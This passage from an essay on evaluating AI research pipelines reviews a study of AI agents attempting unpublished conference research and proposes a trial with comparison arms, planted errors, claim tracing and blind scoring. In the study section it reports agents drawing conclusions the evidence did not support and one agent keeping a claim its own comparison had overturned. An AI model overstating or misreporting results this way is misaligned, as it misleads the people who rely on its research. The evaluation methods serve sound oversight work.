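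These methods work for measurements that average over many similar cases, which a pipeline that writes one research note does not have. They also protect only against fitting the particular questions, and do not correct a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. For research notes, using new questions for each test is safest.

### Papers graded by people who had studied the question

Unpublished research is one source of new questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. The agents could not look up the answers or recall them from training. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions,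 then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering without help, including repairing their computing set-up and running hundreds of experiments. The graders objected mainly to poorly chosen data and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. One agent tested a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its grader called "a huge leap".

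The agents had also settled on their approaches too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. It later compared its method with a rival under the same training budget, and the result overturned its main claim, but the agent did not start again.

Model reviewers identified many of the same faults as the human graders. One reviewer, which was given only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision. Its reviews were milder than the human graders', however, and listed the most serious problems among many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A different automated reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight. Because both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewer would accept a good paper.

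The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, might have preferred their own approach, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team released the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work. When they repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, they saw many of the same problems. Still, two questions are a very small sample, and newer models may do better.

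Ordinary blind review would have other weaknesses. When that conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 40 will be accepted.

Claude Opus 4.8 therefore did well in the study where benchmarks defined success and badly in the one where it had to decide for itself what counted as a good answer. The two studies differed in too many ways to isolate the cause. But anyone who wants to know whether a pipeline writes sound research notes should test it on research notes, because a good benchmark score may not carry over.

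### A trial for the twenty-draft pipeline

To test the invented pipeline, a designer could collect 20 research questions, each with a folder of outside sources that every writer receives. The number of questions matters more than the number of drafts, because a run of 100 drafts yields only one finished note. A single run can also mislead. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, the resulting differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same system.

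The trial has six parts. The costs are rough assumptions for 20 questions, on top of the 2,000 drafts that the normal pipeline writes.

| Part | What it can detect | What it can miss | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Whether D's choices improve the notes | Faults that appear whichever drafts survive | 2,000 drafts |
| Restart from the sources | Whether reusing drafts helps or harms | Faults in the sources or in D's taste | 2,000 drafts |
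| Planted errors | How often known errors survive | Kinds of error that nobody planted | 2,000 drafts and time to write the errors |
| Tracing claims | Claims without outside support | Missing objections, mistakes in the sources | 100 hours |
| Blind expert scoring | Differences in quality that specialists notice | Mistakes that most specialists share | 120 hours |
| Report of every candidate | Selective reporting | Faults common to all candidates | Little storage, but time to read a sample |

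### Two comparison arms

In the first comparison arm, a random draw instead of Model D picks the four seeds in each round and the final note. D still scores the drafts, but the scores have no effect. If experts find these notes as good as the normal ones, D's choices add nothing they can detect. If the notes in both arms become equally overconfident, the cause is probably the rewriting.

In the second arm, every round starts from the brief and the sources, without earlier drafts. D then picks the best of all 100 drafts. If these notes are as good as the normal ones, the pipeline doesn't need seeds. If they are better, the seeds are probably passing on mistakes or bad structure. The prompts are shorter in this arm, so a strict comparison would use the saved tokens for extra drafts.

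Experts can compare the notes from two arms on each question. If the arms were equally good, one of them would win at least 15 of 20 comparisons only about 4% of the time, so a result that lopsided is fairly strong evidence of a difference. But if the normal pipeline's true win rate were 70%, it would reach 15 wins in only 42% of trials, so a 20-question trial that finds no clear winner is weak evidence that the arms are equal. A trial with 50 questions would detect the same difference 78% of the time.

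### Planted errors

The designer runs the normal pipeline another 20 times, each time putting one false statement into a first-round seed. The folder contains the correct information, so a careful model could notice the conflict. The checker must look in the final note for the false statement and for conclusions that depend on it, as in the insulation example.

Suppose none of the 20 errors survives. If the true survival rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting that to 5% gives

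$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

If 20 runs each contain one planted error and none survives, the pipeline could still let through up to 14% of such errors, at 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 5% takes 59 runs in which no error survives, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Planting all 20 errors in one run would take fewer runs but be much less informative, because deleting one paragraph could remove several errors at once.

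A designer who plants a false statement in each run should also plant a true one of the same kind. If 4 of 20 false statements and 5 of 20 true ones reach the final notes, the pipeline is mostly dropping details whether or not they are correct. Without the true statements, the pipeline would seem to have caught 80% of the errors.

Errors that people invent may be easier to catch than the ones models make naturally, so some of the planted errors should come from the same models' earlier drafts. The designer must also keep the contaminated notes out of any archive the pipeline searches, or the pipeline could later use a planted error as a source.

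### Tracing claims to outside sources

A human checker can pick ten claims at random from each of the 60 notes in the three arms and look for a passage in an outside document that supports each one. A document that any model in the pipeline wrote does not count. The checker records whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is only about the same topic. At ten minutes per claim, checking all 600 claims takes 100 hours.

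If the trace log shows that the pipeline wrote a claim before finding a source for it, the checker should also read the other papers the search returned. For a calculated figure, the checker has to trace the inputs and redo the arithmetic.

A reader who has only the finished note can also use this method, but it does not reveal what the note leaves out. To find missing objections, the checker has to list the sources' main reservations and see whether the note mentions them.

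### Blind scoring and a full report

The 60 notes all have the same layout, and two experts score each one without knowing which arm produced it. If each expert spends an hour per note, scoring takes 120 hours and costs $18,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. That may be far more than the drafts cost, so designers will be tempted to replace the experts with another model. They could do so for part of the work if they first checked the model's scores against the experts' on a sample.

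The experts should also receive a few notes of known quality, some sound and some with serious faults. If they can't tell these apart, their scores for the other notes mean little. Including such notes would have resolved the uncertainty about the strict model reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Experts should judge accuracy separately from style, since confident prose can make a weak note seem more credible.

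Before the trial starts, the designer writes down the questions, the measures and the comparisons that will count. The final report covers every run, including failed ones, with all the drafts and their scores. It also lists the versions of the pipeline that the designer tried and abandoned, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the result comes from the first version or the best of thirty.

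If the results lead the designer to change the pipeline, the 20 questions have shaped it, and the next version needs 20 new ones. A designer who expects to make two rounds of changes should collect 60 questions at the start and set aside 40 of them, unread, for the later versions.
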